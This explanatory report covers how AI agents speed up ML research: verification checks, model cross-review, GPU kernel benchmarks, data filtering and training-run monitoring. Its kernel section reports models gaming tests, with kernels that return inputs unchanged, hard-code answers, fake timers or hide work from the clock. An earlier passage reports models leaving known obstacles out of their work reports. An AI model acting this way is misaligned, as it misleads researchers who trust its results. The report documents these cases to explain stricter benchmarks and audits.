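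Other checks take longer but can catch errors in data and evaluation. The human times in this table are rough guesses for the learning-rate project, with an agent writing the code for each check.

| Check | Human time | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting one batch | 5 minutes | Leaks, missing masks, mismatched evaluation |
| Repeating a known baseline | 30 minutes, plus a training run | Errors only in the new method |
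| Ablation | 15 minutes, plus a training run | Errors that affect both versions equally |
| Independent reimplementation | Several hours to several days | The same misreading of an unclear description |
| Review by a second model | 10 minutes, plus the time to examine each alarm | Errors that both models overlook |

Some known baselines follow from simple arithmetic. An untrained language model should give every word roughly the same probability, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 words its loss should start near ln 50,000, or 10.8. A very different value suggests a mistake in the loss calculation or the starting parameters. Repeating a published result tests much more of the code, but it mostly exposes errors that make results worse. Researchers are less likely to look for an error that makes the new method look better, because it gives them the result they hoped for.

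In an ablation, the researcher removes one change to see whether the improvement disappears. In the leak example, the researcher would put the old schedule back but keep the rebuilt training text. If that model also answered 95% of the leaked questions correctly, it would score 0.8 × 62 + 0.2 × 95 = 68.6%, more than the new schedule's 67%. The apparent gain would then have to come from something other than the schedule. The check takes little human time because the researcher changes only one setting, but it needs another training run.

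Independent reimplementation, which means writing the method again from its description and comparing the two programs, can find errors that don't show up in the usual charts. *TTrace* (2025) notes that a distributed training program with a silent bug may produce loss and gradient curves much like those of a correct reference program. It therefore compares intermediate values in the two programs, using a threshold for differences based on how large ordinary rounding errors can become. With agents, second implementations take much less effort to write, but someone still has to decide which program is right when their results differ.

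### Can models check each other?

If AI writes code faster than people can check it, an obvious solution is to have AI check it too. This is already common practice. In an account of a talk about its coding agent Codex, OpenAI reports that Codex reviews every internal pull request. That shows automatic review is practical enough to use on every pull request, but not how many silent errors it catches.

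A second model helps more if it misses different errors than the first. Suppose each model finds 47% of the errors in a project, about the best rate on real mismatches in SciCoQA. Together they find 72% (1 − 0.53²) if their misses are independent, but still only 47% if they miss the same errors. The result for models trained on similar text is probably somewhere in between. Both models also lack any information missing from the material they read. For example, if a paper doesn't say how the loss is averaged, neither model can learn from it which average the researcher intended.

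Using several models also increases false alarms. If two models each wrongly flag 20% of correct files and their mistakes are independent, together they will flag 36%. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Dude*, which uses several agents to compare papers with code. Papers describe a method in less detail than code does, and the agents reported many harmless differences as discrepancies. Liu and colleagues had the agents negotiate over descriptions at the same level of detail and filtered out unimportant findings in two stages. This improved recall and precision by up to 22.8% over other methods, so several models can be better than one if something limits their false alarms.

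A reviewer should not rely on the first agent's account of its work. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from reports of their work. A second model that reads only the report may therefore not detect that a test failed or that part of the data was missing. The reviewer should have the complete record, since the accuracy of Luo and colleagues' auditor rose from 51% to 74% with logs and code.

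AI reviewers are more useful when they run tests than when they only give opinions. In the migration experiments described earlier, giving an agent a second round usually did more harm than good, but making it compare its code with the running original helped. A reviewing agent can likewise search the training text for the test questions, or change a later word and check whether the model's earlier predictions stay the same. The researcher can confirm either result in minutes without trusting either agent's judgement.

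## How well does AI write and optimise GPU kernels?

AI agents can write kernels for single operations that run faster than expert-written ones, but much of the speedup disappears when the kernels run inside a complete model. The work suits AI because a program can check and time every attempt. Models have also found ways to cheat these tests, so some of the most impressive results were false.

Fast kernels matter for research because slow code can make a good idea impractical to test. But a kernel that runs ten times as fast doesn't speed up the researcher's work tenfold, because writing it may have taken a month. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* page gives the example of a researcher with a promising new form of attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others. The first version runs five times slower than ordinary attention, so the researcher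 spends weeks writing kernels before a fair comparison is possible. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) note in *KernelBench* that the FlashAttention kernel appeared five years after the type of model it speeds up.

### What makes a kernel fast

GPUs do arithmetic so quickly that many operations spend most of their time waiting for data. A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory next to its arithmetic units. A good kernel moves as little data as possible between the two memories.

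One way to do this is fusion, which carries out several operations in one kernel so that intermediate results never go back to main memory. Suppose the researcher in the learning-rate project gives each part of a billion-parameter model its own learning rate. Each update multiplies the gradient by a factor that limits sudden jumps, then by the learning rates, and subtracts the result from the parameters. A simple program runs a separate kernel for each step and stores the rates as a list with one entry per parameter. At four bytes per number, a list of that length takes up 4 GB.

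| Kernel | Reads | Writes | Memory traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the gradient | Gradient | Temporary list A | 8 GB |
| Multiply by the rates | List A, rates | Temporary list B | 12 GB |
| Subtract | Parameters, list B | Parameters | 12 GB |
| All three kernels | 5 lists | 3 lists | 32 GB |
| One fused kernel | Gradient, rates, parameters | Parameters | 16 GB |

On a GPU that moves 4 terabytes per second, the three kernels take 8 milliseconds and the fused kernel takes 4. Little of that time is arithmetic, since a GPU that does 60 trillion operations a second finishes three billion in 0.05 milliseconds. If the researcher notices that all the parameters in one part share a rate, the kernel can read one number per part instead of a 4 GB list, which cuts the traffic to 12 GB and the time to 3 milliseconds. Existing compilers are good at simple fusion, but Ouyang and colleagues note that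 the fastest kernels often need changes to the algorithm that a compiler can't make.

Tiling reduces memory traffic in matrix multiplication, where each number is used in many calculations. Without reuse, multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns means reading 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, numbers from main memory. A tiled kernel loads a small block of each matrix into the fast memory and uses each number many times before loading the next blocks. With blocks of 128 by 128, it reads about 1.1 billion numbers from main memory, 128 times fewer.

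Lower precision also helps. Storing the gradient in two bytes per number instead of four would save another 2 GB per update in the example. NVIDIA's GPUs also have Tensor Cores, units that multiply small blocks of matrices very quickly at lower precision. Models differ in how much precision they need, so the researcher has to decide what loss of accuracy is acceptable.

### How the search works

An agent usually starts from a slow but correct reference version in PyTorch. It writes a kernel and tries to compile it. If the kernel compiles, a test runs both versions on the same random inputs and compares their outputs. If the outputs agree within a tolerance, the test times both versions over many runs. The agent keeps the fastest correct kernel. It then reads the error messages and a breakdown of where the time went, and tries again until its budget runs out.

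AlphaEvolve, a proprietary system from Google DeepMind, uses a more elaborate version of this loop. It keeps a varied collection of programs and has language models modify them, rather than always continuing from the fastest one. This helps because a slow program with a good structure may need only a few changes to become the fastest.

In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried three open-source systems of this kind on ten problems in computer systems. They argue that performance work suits AI because researchers can test a candidate cheaply by running it, can usually tell whether the system still behaves correctly, and need to change only a small amount of code. Each search took eight hours or less and cost at most $30.

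OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, looked for a better way to spread the parts of a large model across GPUs. It found a method that balanced the load as well as a proprietary program did but ran 13 times as fast. On another problem, reducing the cost of moving data between cloud providers, it found no improvement on the published solution.

People still have to choose the problem, build the test and write up the result. Over 30 systems researchers surveyed by Cheng and colleagues said that designing and evaluating solutions, the two stages that the loop automates, take up roughly 40% of total research time. If those stages took no human time and the others took as long as before, the whole project would be about 1.7 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.6).

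### Scores on KernelBench

KernelBench, the benchmark that Ouyang and colleagues introduced in February 2025, has 250 tasks. Each gives the model a PyTorch program and asks for a faster one. The main measure is

fast_p = tasks with a correct kernel that runs more than p times as fast as the reference ÷ all tasks

Suppose a model writes correct kernels for eight of ten tasks. Five of those kernels run faster than the reference, and two of those five run more than twice as fast. The model's fast_0 is then 80%, its fast_1 is 50% and its fast_2 is 20%.

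In the first tests, the best models beat ordinary PyTorch on fewer than a fifth of tasks, and many of their kernels crashed or gave wrong results. The models may have struggled because they had seen few examples, since CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming GPUs, made up only 0.073% of a popular collection of training code.

Repeated attempts and feedback from the compiler and the timing test all helped a lot. On sequences of operations, DeepSeek-V3's fast_1 rose from 4% with one attempt to 37% with a hundred. But the model never produced a correct kernel for any of a group of 34 convolution tasks, so repeated attempts can't always make up for gaps in a model's knowledge.

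The newer scores in this table come from *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models in May 2026. All figures are fast_1, and each is the best result any model achieved.

| Tasks | One attempt, 2025 | Repeated feedback, 2025 | Best of five attempts, stricter test, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 12% | 43% | 52% |
| Sequences of operations | 36% | 72% | 65% |
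| Whole model architectures | 12% | 18% | 38% |

The 2026 models had no feedback and had to beat a faster version of PyTorch, so the fall from 72% to 65% doesn't mean that models got worse. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best of them overall, wrote correct kernels for at least 96% of tasks at every level, so the main difficulty is now making kernels fast rather than correct.

Its correct kernels ran on average 0.88 times as fast as PyTorch. That average understates their usefulness, because a researcher would use only the ones that beat PyTorch and keep PyTorch for the rest. Stronger models have also come out since May.

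Agents that can test and revise their kernels should do better than models that answer once. *EGG* (Han, Fan and colleagues, 2026) had an agent first choose the structure of the computation and then tune it to the hardware, for example by changing the tiles. The agent's kernels ran on average 2.13 times as fast as PyTorch across KernelBench and some real workloads. Such averages depend heavily on which PyTorch settings the researchers compare against.

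### Kernels that only look fast

GPT-5.5's kernels would have averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed under KernelBench's usual test, instead of 0.88. Most of the difference comes from how the PyTorch reference is run. PyTorch has a one-line setting that lets Tensor Cores handle ordinary 32-bit matrix multiplication with slightly less precision, and the usual test leaves it off. On sequences of operations, turning it on lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, so many kernels had beaten PyTorch only because the setting was off.

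Other kernels exploited the correctness test. For example, GPT-5.5 had to write a kernel for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Its kernel checked whether the input had the same shape as the test input and, if so, returned the input unchanged. The test used only positive numbers, so this output was correct, and the kernel appeared to run 374 times as fast as PyTorch.

The best-known case involves the AI CUDA Engineer, a kernel-writing system from Sakana AI. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) recounts follow-up research that found such systems could pass KernelBench's checks with apparent speedups of 50 to 120 times. Some kernels had hard-coded answers for particular inputs, and others relied on assumptions about the model's parameters. The researchers responded with a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench.

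Agents have also interfered with the timing. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that its checks rejected 589 agent submissions, or 14.5% of the total. These were the most common reasons.

| What the kernel did | Share of all submissions | Why it looked fast |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated with fewer digits than the task required | 6.4% | The rounded result still passed the correctness test |
| Replaced the timing functions | 3.3% | The clock reported a false time |
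| Moved work to a separate GPU queue | 2.5% | The timer didn't record that queue |
| Saved the answer and returned it again | 1.6% | The timed runs did no real work |

The true share may be higher, since these figures include only what the checks caught. Using fewer digits is a legitimate optimisation if the researcher allows it, so whether it counts as cheating depends on the task.

Newer benchmarks close many of these loopholes. Zhang and colleagues also test each kernel on input values three times as large, a hundredth as large, and with the opposite sign. *CANN Bench* (2026), which covers Huawei's Ascend chips, protects the timing code and checks that the submitted kernel did the work itself. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs kernels inside real serving software and measures how long users wait for text, using a timer in a separate process that the kernel can't reach.

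*SOL-ExecBench* compares kernels with the limits of the hardware, so researchers can easily spot impossible results. In the learning-rate example, the best kernel has to move 12 GB, which takes at least 3 milliseconds at 4 terabytes per second. If an agent reports half a millisecond, the kernel skipped some of the work or the time was measured incorrectly.

### Agents against expert kernels

The most convincing results compare agents' kernels with code that experts have already optimised. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes agents that wrote three kernels for NVIDIA's B200 GPU without any hand-written CUDA code. All three were faster than the kernels in FlashInfer, a library of specialised code for running language models. One also ran 1,101 times as fast as the PyTorch version, but mostly because the PyTorch version was so slow.

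Together AI's *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* compares kernels written by agents with megakernels written by the company's engineers. Megakernels are large kernels that combine many of a model's operations. On a small language model, the agents' kernels generated 2,118 tokens per second, 28% more than the megakernels' 1,649. This is stronger evidence than a result on one operation because it covers a whole model, though the company is describing its own product.

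People still improve the results. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) cites research on a FlashInfer contest in which agents with human help beat fully autonomous agents on every kernel. That research didn't isolate what the people contributed. In earlier work on ordinary code, human feedback raised models' success at repairing their own programs by more than half, partly because people suggested structural changes that the models missed. One example of such a change is reading one learning rate per part instead of a full list.

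### How much faster do people work?

None of these comparisons measures a researcher's time, but METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes closer. Participants tried to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further on new data. Each had eight hours of active working time and used either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

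Both groups used AI, so the study doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it. The speed-up with Fable 5 over no AI would be 1.8 if Opus 4.6 saved no time, and about 3.6 if Opus 4.6 halved the time a person needs to reach that result.

Giving everyone the same task avoids a problem in METR's second trial, where developers increasingly chose which tasks to include. But a single task can't represent research as a whole, and this one has an unusually clear goal. The ratio could also differ for an easier or harder target, because each further improvement tends to take longer to find. METR published the study as a preliminary note, which gets less review than its full research posts.

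### Why a whole serving system is harder

A fast kernel does not guarantee a fast system, which may help explain why OpenAI's agents completed only 25% of inference and serving tasks without intervention. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee et al., 2026) tested five agents on kernels from 11 real models and compared their kernels with those in production software. The agents' kernels ran 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast in isolation, but complete models using them ran at most 1.25 times as fast.

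Part of the reason is that each kernel accounts for only part of a model's running time, just as each task takes up only part of a project. If a kernel takes up a quarter of the running time and becomes five times as fast, the whole model runs 1.25 times as fast. Even if the kernel took no time at all, the model would run only 1.33 times as fast.

Kernels that work alone can also fail when combined. Only 20% of the agents' winning sets of kernels ran correctly in complete models without changes. Of the winning kernels for whole layers, 37% broke when they used the same agent's kernels for the smaller operations inside them. Some of these failures came from the order in which the agents wrote the kernels, since the number of correct layers rose from 45 to 80 when they built the layers on smaller kernels that were already final.

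An agent that does better on isolated kernels can do worse in complete models. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did at least as well as an agent called KDA at every level on isolated kernels, but KDA scored three times as high as Claude Code in complete models.

Testing a complete model is also harder. Two correct runs of the same language model can produce different text, so Oliaro and colleagues first had to measure how much the original model's output varied between runs. The tests also take much longer, so an agent can try fewer ideas in the same time. A single agent used up to 2,500 hours on the 11 models.

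A kernel can also help one part of a system at the expense of another. Zhang and colleagues found that 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels increased peak memory use, which in a serving system leaves less memory for other users' requests. When a model runs on several GPUs, a kernel that is 1.5 times as fast on one GPU can still slow the whole model, because the GPUs also have to exchange data.

A kernel benchmark specifies which code to speed up, but in a serving system the agent has to find the bottleneck itself. *ISO-Bench* (2026) tests this with 54 tasks drawn from real changes to the serving programs vLLM and SGLang. It checks both whether the agent worked on the right bottleneck and whether the system became faster.

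*ServerBench* (2026) leaves even more decisions to the agent, which has to design a complete server and choose how many sessions it handles at once. The goal is to provide as much useful service as possible per dollar of GPU time. The benchmark replays coding sessions in which later requests depend on earlier ones, so one slow answer can delay the rest of a session. Accepting more sessions uses the GPUs more fully but can make every user wait longer, and the agent has to run its own experiments to find a good balance.

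## What does AI speed up in preparing training data?

AI speeds up much of the work that comes before a new dataset is tested. A real test requires training a model on the data, whereas a program can test a new GPU kernel in seconds. AI writes the code that collects and cleans data, it judges or labels individual items, and it generates new ones. Writing the code saves programmers time. Labelling and generation mostly add work that people could never have done at this scale, so most of the hours they seem to save are hours nobody would have spent.

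### Writing the pipeline

A data pipeline is a set of programs that download raw material, extract the useful part, remove duplicates and junk, and pack the rest into training files. This is mostly routine code, and agents seldom fail to get it running. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026), coding agents wrote scripts to select training data, submitted the result for a test and revised the script. Of more than 500 rounds, fewer than ten crashed, not counting crashes caused by outside incidents.

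Agents can also trace faults in the data itself. In 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, had an agent prepare data for a model that answers questions about images. One training run failed after more than six hours because a single image had a malformed header. The agent used the time of the failure and the last saved checkpoint to work out which part of a list of 12 million samples the run had been reading. Without searching the 4.3 terabytes of data, it found and removed the image and another like it, then wrote a scanner for future imports. Hugging Face didn't compare the agent's time with a person's, so the size of the speed-up is unknown.

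### How model-based filtering works

Most web text is poor training material. Older filters apply fixed rules, such as dropping every line that doesn't end in punctuation. Since 2024, the dominant method of model-based filtering has been to have a large model rate a sample of pages, then train a small classifier to imitate the ratings (*propella-1*, 2026). The best-known dataset filtered this way is FineWeb-Edu, from *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024).

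| Step | What happened in FineWeb-Edu | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| A large model scores a sample | Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value | 460,000 pages |
| A small classifier learns the scores | A regression model learned to predict Llama's ratings | 410,000 pages for training, 50,000 for validation |
| The classifier filters the corpus | It scored every page, and only pages with at least 3 points stayed | 15 trillion tokens reduced to 1.3 trillion, in 6,000 GPU hours |
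| A trained model tests the result | The researchers compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered text | 1.71 billion parameters, 350 billion tokens |

In the first step, the large model follows a prompt to score each page by adding up points. A page earns one point for containing some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains advertisements, and a third point if it suits school use and introduces key concepts. A plant shop's page that mentions photosynthesis might get one point, and a clear lesson on photosynthesis three or more. The prompt focuses on school-level knowledge because the model might otherwise give higher scores to highly technical pages, such as abstracts of research papers.

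The small classifier is there to save money. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu with a large model would cost about $46 million at the prices of Gemini Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, and the corpus that the classifier had to score is more than ten times as large. The classifier converts each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and calculates a score from it. On the validation pages, the classifier reached an F1 score of 82%. F1 combines precision and recall, and here it measures agreement with Llama's ratings, which may be wrong.

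Only the last step, comparing a model trained on filtered text with one trained on unfiltered text, shows whether the filter was worth using. The model trained on filtered text scored 37% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and the other scored 33%. On ARC, a set of school science questions, they scored 57% and 46%.

### The labelling hours avoided

Suppose a web page has 500 words and a person reads and scores it at 250 words a minute. Each page takes two minutes, so the 460,000 pages in the sample would take about 15,300 hours, or eight and a half years of full-time work. Reading the whole corpus of 15 trillion tokens, roughly 11 trillion words, would take 750 million hours.

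If the researchers spent 40 hours on the prompt and on checking the ratings, the speed-up over 15,300 hours of rating by hand is about 380 times. This number means little because, as with the dashboards described earlier, nobody would have done the work by hand, and the researchers would have relied on rules instead.

Penedo and colleagues also developed filtering rules, the alternative to model-based filtering. They calculated more than 50 statistics for a better and a worse version of the same web data, including the share of lines that end in punctuation. They used these to derive 16 candidate rules, tested them by training models, and kept three. Those three removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. Model-based filtering therefore mainly produces better data, and it may not reduce researchers' working time at all.

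People still label data by hand, but often only to choose the model that labels the rest. For a Romanian dataset, *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) describes annotating 50 texts by hand and adding 50 translated ones that already had scores. At two minutes per text, the manual annotation takes less than two hours.

### What has changed since FineWeb-Edu

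The original prompt is still in use. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) uses it and adds only the language of the page. Most improvements are to the steps before and after the prompt is run.

*propella-1* judges more than educational value, rating each document on 18 properties. Its developers have released over three billion annotations, so other groups can build their own filters without paying for new ones. Combining several classifiers also widens the selection. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared FineWeb-Edu's classifier with a second one and found that only 368 websites were in the top thousand for both.

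Later filters also waste less text. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) presents a classifier that judges single lines, so it can remove the advertisements from a good article and keep the rest. For a German model, *From Data to Device* (2026) used a language model to rephrase pages that scored just below the desired quality, instead of discarding them.

Better classifiers need better training examples. *MiniCPM4* (2025) trained a simpler type of classifier, which takes much less compute to run, on examples that had already improved a language model in tests. It is hard to say which newer method is best. The filter in *TBDFiltering* (2026) beat the FineWeb-Edu method in tests with models trained on 172 billion tokens, but the two filters used different large models for scoring, which could explain the difference.

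### Can agents choose or build datasets?

Agents select data well when they can train a model on each selection and see its score. Kang and colleagues asked agents to choose 10,000 of 665,000 examples for training a model on images and text. Each agent had ten rounds of selection. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Training examples | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8 |
| 10,000 at random, average of ten runs | 31.9 |
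| 10,000 at random, best of ten runs | 32.5 |
| 10,000 chosen by two published methods | 33.2 and 33.3 |
| 10,000 chosen by Claude Code | 33.7 |
| 10,000 chosen by Claude Code when it had to adapt published methods | 34.0 |
| All 665,000 | 37.1 |

Each agent's figure is the average of its best rounds from three sessions, so the fair comparison is with the best random run. This reduces Claude Code's advantage from 1.8 points to 1.2, which is still enough to match methods that researchers had designed for the purpose.

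The agent searched narrowly, though. It tried a new type of strategy in only 27% of rounds and otherwise adjusted what it already had, such as by taking a few more examples from one source. Giving it a list of strategies or summaries of papers did not improve its best result. When the instructions required it to implement a published method in every round, the share of new strategies rose to 67% and its best selection scored 34.9.

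Hugging Face's experiment was much larger. Five researchers had spent months on the company's own mixture of image and text data, using more than 200,000 GPU hours. The agent had a budget of 11,000 GPU hours and trained 19 models. Its best mixture raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 58.8% to 62.8%, with gains on all ten. This comparison favours the agent, which started from the collection that the researchers had built and could pick the best of its 19 runs using the same benchmarks.

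Without feedback from training, agents do little better than chance. *DataSense-Bench* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) let agents inspect the data and run the base model on it for up to four hours, but not train anything. Each agent chose five groups of examples and ranked them by how useful it expected them to be. The researchers then trained a model on each group.

On tasks in a computer terminal, the agents' top-ranked groups gave average scores of 11.0 to 12.5, compared with 11.6 for a random group. On tasks that involve calling software tools, they gave 35.1 to 36.5, compared with 34.8 for a random group. Scores varied by about a point between repeats, so many of these differences could be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra ranked the best group first in all three attempts on the tool tasks but in only one of three on the terminal tasks.

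The agents drew opposite conclusions from much the same evidence. One preferred examples on which the base model had a high loss, presumably because there was more to learn from them, while another preferred examples with a low loss. Both rules sound reasonable. Selecting a dataset cost most agents about $11 or less in fees, so a plausible dataset is now cheap, but it may be no better than a random one.

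Generated data can make a model worse. In *DataPrep-Bench*, Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used 12 AI methods to turn textbooks and other sources into questions and answers. They fine-tuned two models on these plus a general set of instructions, and compared them with models fine-tuned on the general set alone.

| Model and subject | General set alone | With generated data | Methods that helped |
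|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, finance | 15.1 | 27.4 to 36.5 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, finance | 57.8 | 41.9 to 64.8 | 2 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 13.2 | 3.1 to 9.3 | 0 of 12 |

Qwen was already much better at finance, so it probably had less to gain from simple questions. A person could not have told just by reading the generated finance data that it would help one model and usually harm the other.

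Newer systems check and revise the data they generate. The agent in Meta's *Autodata* looks for errors and gaps in its examples and uses what it finds to write the next batch. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) also has the agent train a model after each revision, which makes the feedback more reliable but much slower.

Generating data can also be too slow to be useful. Hugging Face expected its agent to create a lot of new data, but the agent never started a large labelling job. It calculated that eight GPUs could label about 57,000 images a day, or 0.6% of the samples in one mixture. Hugging Face considered this short-sighted, since several long jobs might have produced enough data to help.

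### Where the data goes wrong

A filter can score pages on style instead of substance. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model reword 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style without changing the information. The rewording raised the pages' average score on FineWeb-Edu's classifier from 1.19 to 1.49. Across the three classifiers they tested, roughly 5% to 7% of pages passed the filter only after rewording.

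The large model's labels are part of the problem. Human annotators scored 100 of these pages an average of 0.77 points lower than the model did. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewording, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller. A classifier trained on inflated labels also scores pages too high, and validating it against the same labels can't reveal the error.

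High accuracy can also hide a useless classifier. If 5 of 100 pages are good, a classifier that rejects every page is 95% accurate but finds none of the good ones. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) reports two Arabic classifiers that had high accuracy but an F1 score of 0 on one set of pages.

Filtering also removes rare or unfashionable material. FineWeb-Edu contains proportionally more text on education and history than the unfiltered data, and less on business, entertainment and travel. The model trained on unfiltered text was better at predicting Reddit posts and tweets in African American English. Benchmarks made of school questions don't measure this loss.

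Removing duplicates can also do harm. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all their web snapshots at once. This left only 10% of the text in one old snapshot, and that text was worse training material than the 90% they had removed. They switched to removing duplicates within each snapshot.

Quality filters can also concentrate leaked test questions, because these are well written and educational. If a filter keeps the top 5% of a corpus and that part contains all the leaked questions, those questions become 20 times as common in the training data. *Gaperon* (2025) found that one widely used classifier has about this effect, while the Gaperon developers' own classifier did not noticeably favour test questions. Some overlap is harmless. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) found that FineWeb-Edu overlapped most with three benchmarks, but the shared text came from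 background passages, not answers.

Leaked answers can change which model looks best. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks. One, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, could write out 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, with their reference solutions. It had the highest average score of the four, 85.2, but the lowest, 68.6, when the researchers counted every leaked question as wrong. This correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those questions anyway.

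Researchers can find most of these problems before training, but not how much they matter.

| Problem | Check before training | What only a trained model shows |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer rewards style | Reword some pages and score them again | Whether the bias makes the model worse |
| Rare topics disappear | Compare the topics before and after filtering | Which abilities suffer |
| Test questions leak | Search the data for the questions | How many the model has memorised |
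| Labels are plausible but wrong | Have experts label a sample | Whether there are enough errors to matter |
| The filter is too strict | Read some of the rejected pages | Which threshold works best |
| Generated examples are correct but unhelpful | None that is reliable | Whether they improve this particular model |

### Why deciding what data is good remains slow

A score that took little compute and predicted the result of training would remove the delay, but no such score works everywhere. Liang and colleagues tested 18 scores, including FineWeb-Edu's classifier. The best score in mathematics had a correlation of 0.86 with the trained models' results, but its correlation was weak in finance and law. Some scores were negatively correlated with results for certain subjects and models. In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025), filtering with a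 classifier trained on FineWeb-Edu's labels brought no improvement over unfiltered text, which the researchers learned only by training a model.

Researchers therefore still train models to evaluate data. *OpenDataArena* (2025) compares over 120 datasets by fine-tuning a model on each. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) tests filters by training a one-billion-parameter model on 103 billion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations this takes is 6 × parameters × tokens, or about 6 × 10²⁰. A GPU that performs 400 trillion operations a second would need around 430 hours.

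In Hugging Face's experiment, testing a data mixture took 38 hours on eight GPUs, and the agent could run four tests at once. Testing 12 mixtures would take three rounds, or almost five days, even if the agent wrote each recipe instantly. Little of that is human working time, so the agent can greatly reduce the researcher's working time without producing results any sooner.

The results can also mislead. Hugging Face's agent found that, on four benchmarks, one model's score varied about as much between late checkpoints as scores varied across seven different mixtures. It also spent several experiments trying to fix an apparent weakness on ScienceQA, a set of school questions. The fault was in the grading program, which rejected a correct answer letter if a blank line and an explanation followed it. With the grading fixed, one mixture went from 4.6 points behind the baseline to 1.6 points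 ahead.

Even a reliable result may not hold for a larger model. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that the best share of the data to keep depends on how much computing power is available for training. The filter that performs best in a small test may therefore be too strict for the final run, and the only sure way to find out is to run a test that uses more computing power.

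## Can agents launch experiments and watch over training runs?

Agents can launch training runs, watch them overnight and restart the ones that fail. This saves researchers a lot of attention but much less calendar time, because a six-hour run still takes six hours. OpenAI's agents monitor runs well, with a 79% success rate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the same rate.

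### From launch to results

Suppose each of the 24 runs in the learning-rate project takes six hours on one GPU, and the group has eight GPUs. The sweep needs three rounds, or 18 hours, so if it starts at 17:00 it ends at 11:00 the next day.

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve chips | Ask the cluster for eight GPUs | Other teams' jobs are ahead in the queue |
| Launch | Start each run with its own schedule, peak rate and seed | Two runs write to the same folder |
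| Confirm that the run is healthy | Check the speed and the loss over the first few hundred updates | The run reads the wrong dataset |
| Watch | Follow the loss and the hardware | A fault leaves no mark on the loss |
| Restart | Resume from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of training | The same error comes back |
| Stop bad runs | End runs that can't give a useful result | The run would have recovered |
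| Collect results | Gather the final scores and list the failures | A crashed run's last score looks like a final one |

Without an agent, the researcher launches the sweep, watches the first half hour and goes home. Overnight, ordinary software can start the next run when a GPU becomes free, restart crashed runs and call someone's phone when there is a problem. But a restart script will keep restarting a run even if the same error is bound to return, and whoever gets the alert still has to log in and find the cause. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of how the company trained its language model SmolLM3, mentions debugging the data loader at 2 a.m.

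An agent can watch a training run without reading the charts continuously. In the eight-hour session described earlier, Zimmer and colleagues' agent set itself timers of 45, 60 and 90 minutes. Their longest session ran for over 20 hours and sent experiments to several machines without human intervention. Meta's Ranking Engineer Agent, which runs experiments on the models that choose advertisements, instead launches a job, shuts down, and resumes when a background system reports that the job has finished (Meta, 2026).

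An agent that checks a training run once an hour finds a fault half an hour late on average, and one that wakes only when a job ends can miss that a model has stopped learning while its job is still running. Adding ordinary alerts that wake the agent solves most of this.

A researcher on the reinforcement learning team at the Chinese AI company MiniMax discusses an idea with an agent, which helps with the literature, prepares the data and launches the experiment. While the experiment runs, the agent reads logs, analyses the measurements, fixes code and runs quick tests of the fixes.

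### Harmless spikes and real faults

In a healthy run, the loss fluctuates from batch to batch and sometimes jumps. To interpret a jump, an agent also looks at the gradient norm, the number of words processed per second, and each machine's temperature and memory errors.

| Cause | What the loss does | Other signs | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless spike | Jumps, then soon returns to its earlier course | Little else changes for long | Record it and carry on |
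| Divergence | Keeps rising, or stops being a valid number | The gradient stays unusually long | Stop, or go back to a checkpoint and lower the learning rate |
| Data fault | Jumps each time the run reaches the same batch | The batch contains garbled or repetitive text | Remove the batch and resume |
| Broken machine | Jumps on one machine but not on others | That machine is slow, hot or reporting errors | Replace it and resume from a checkpoint saved before the fault |

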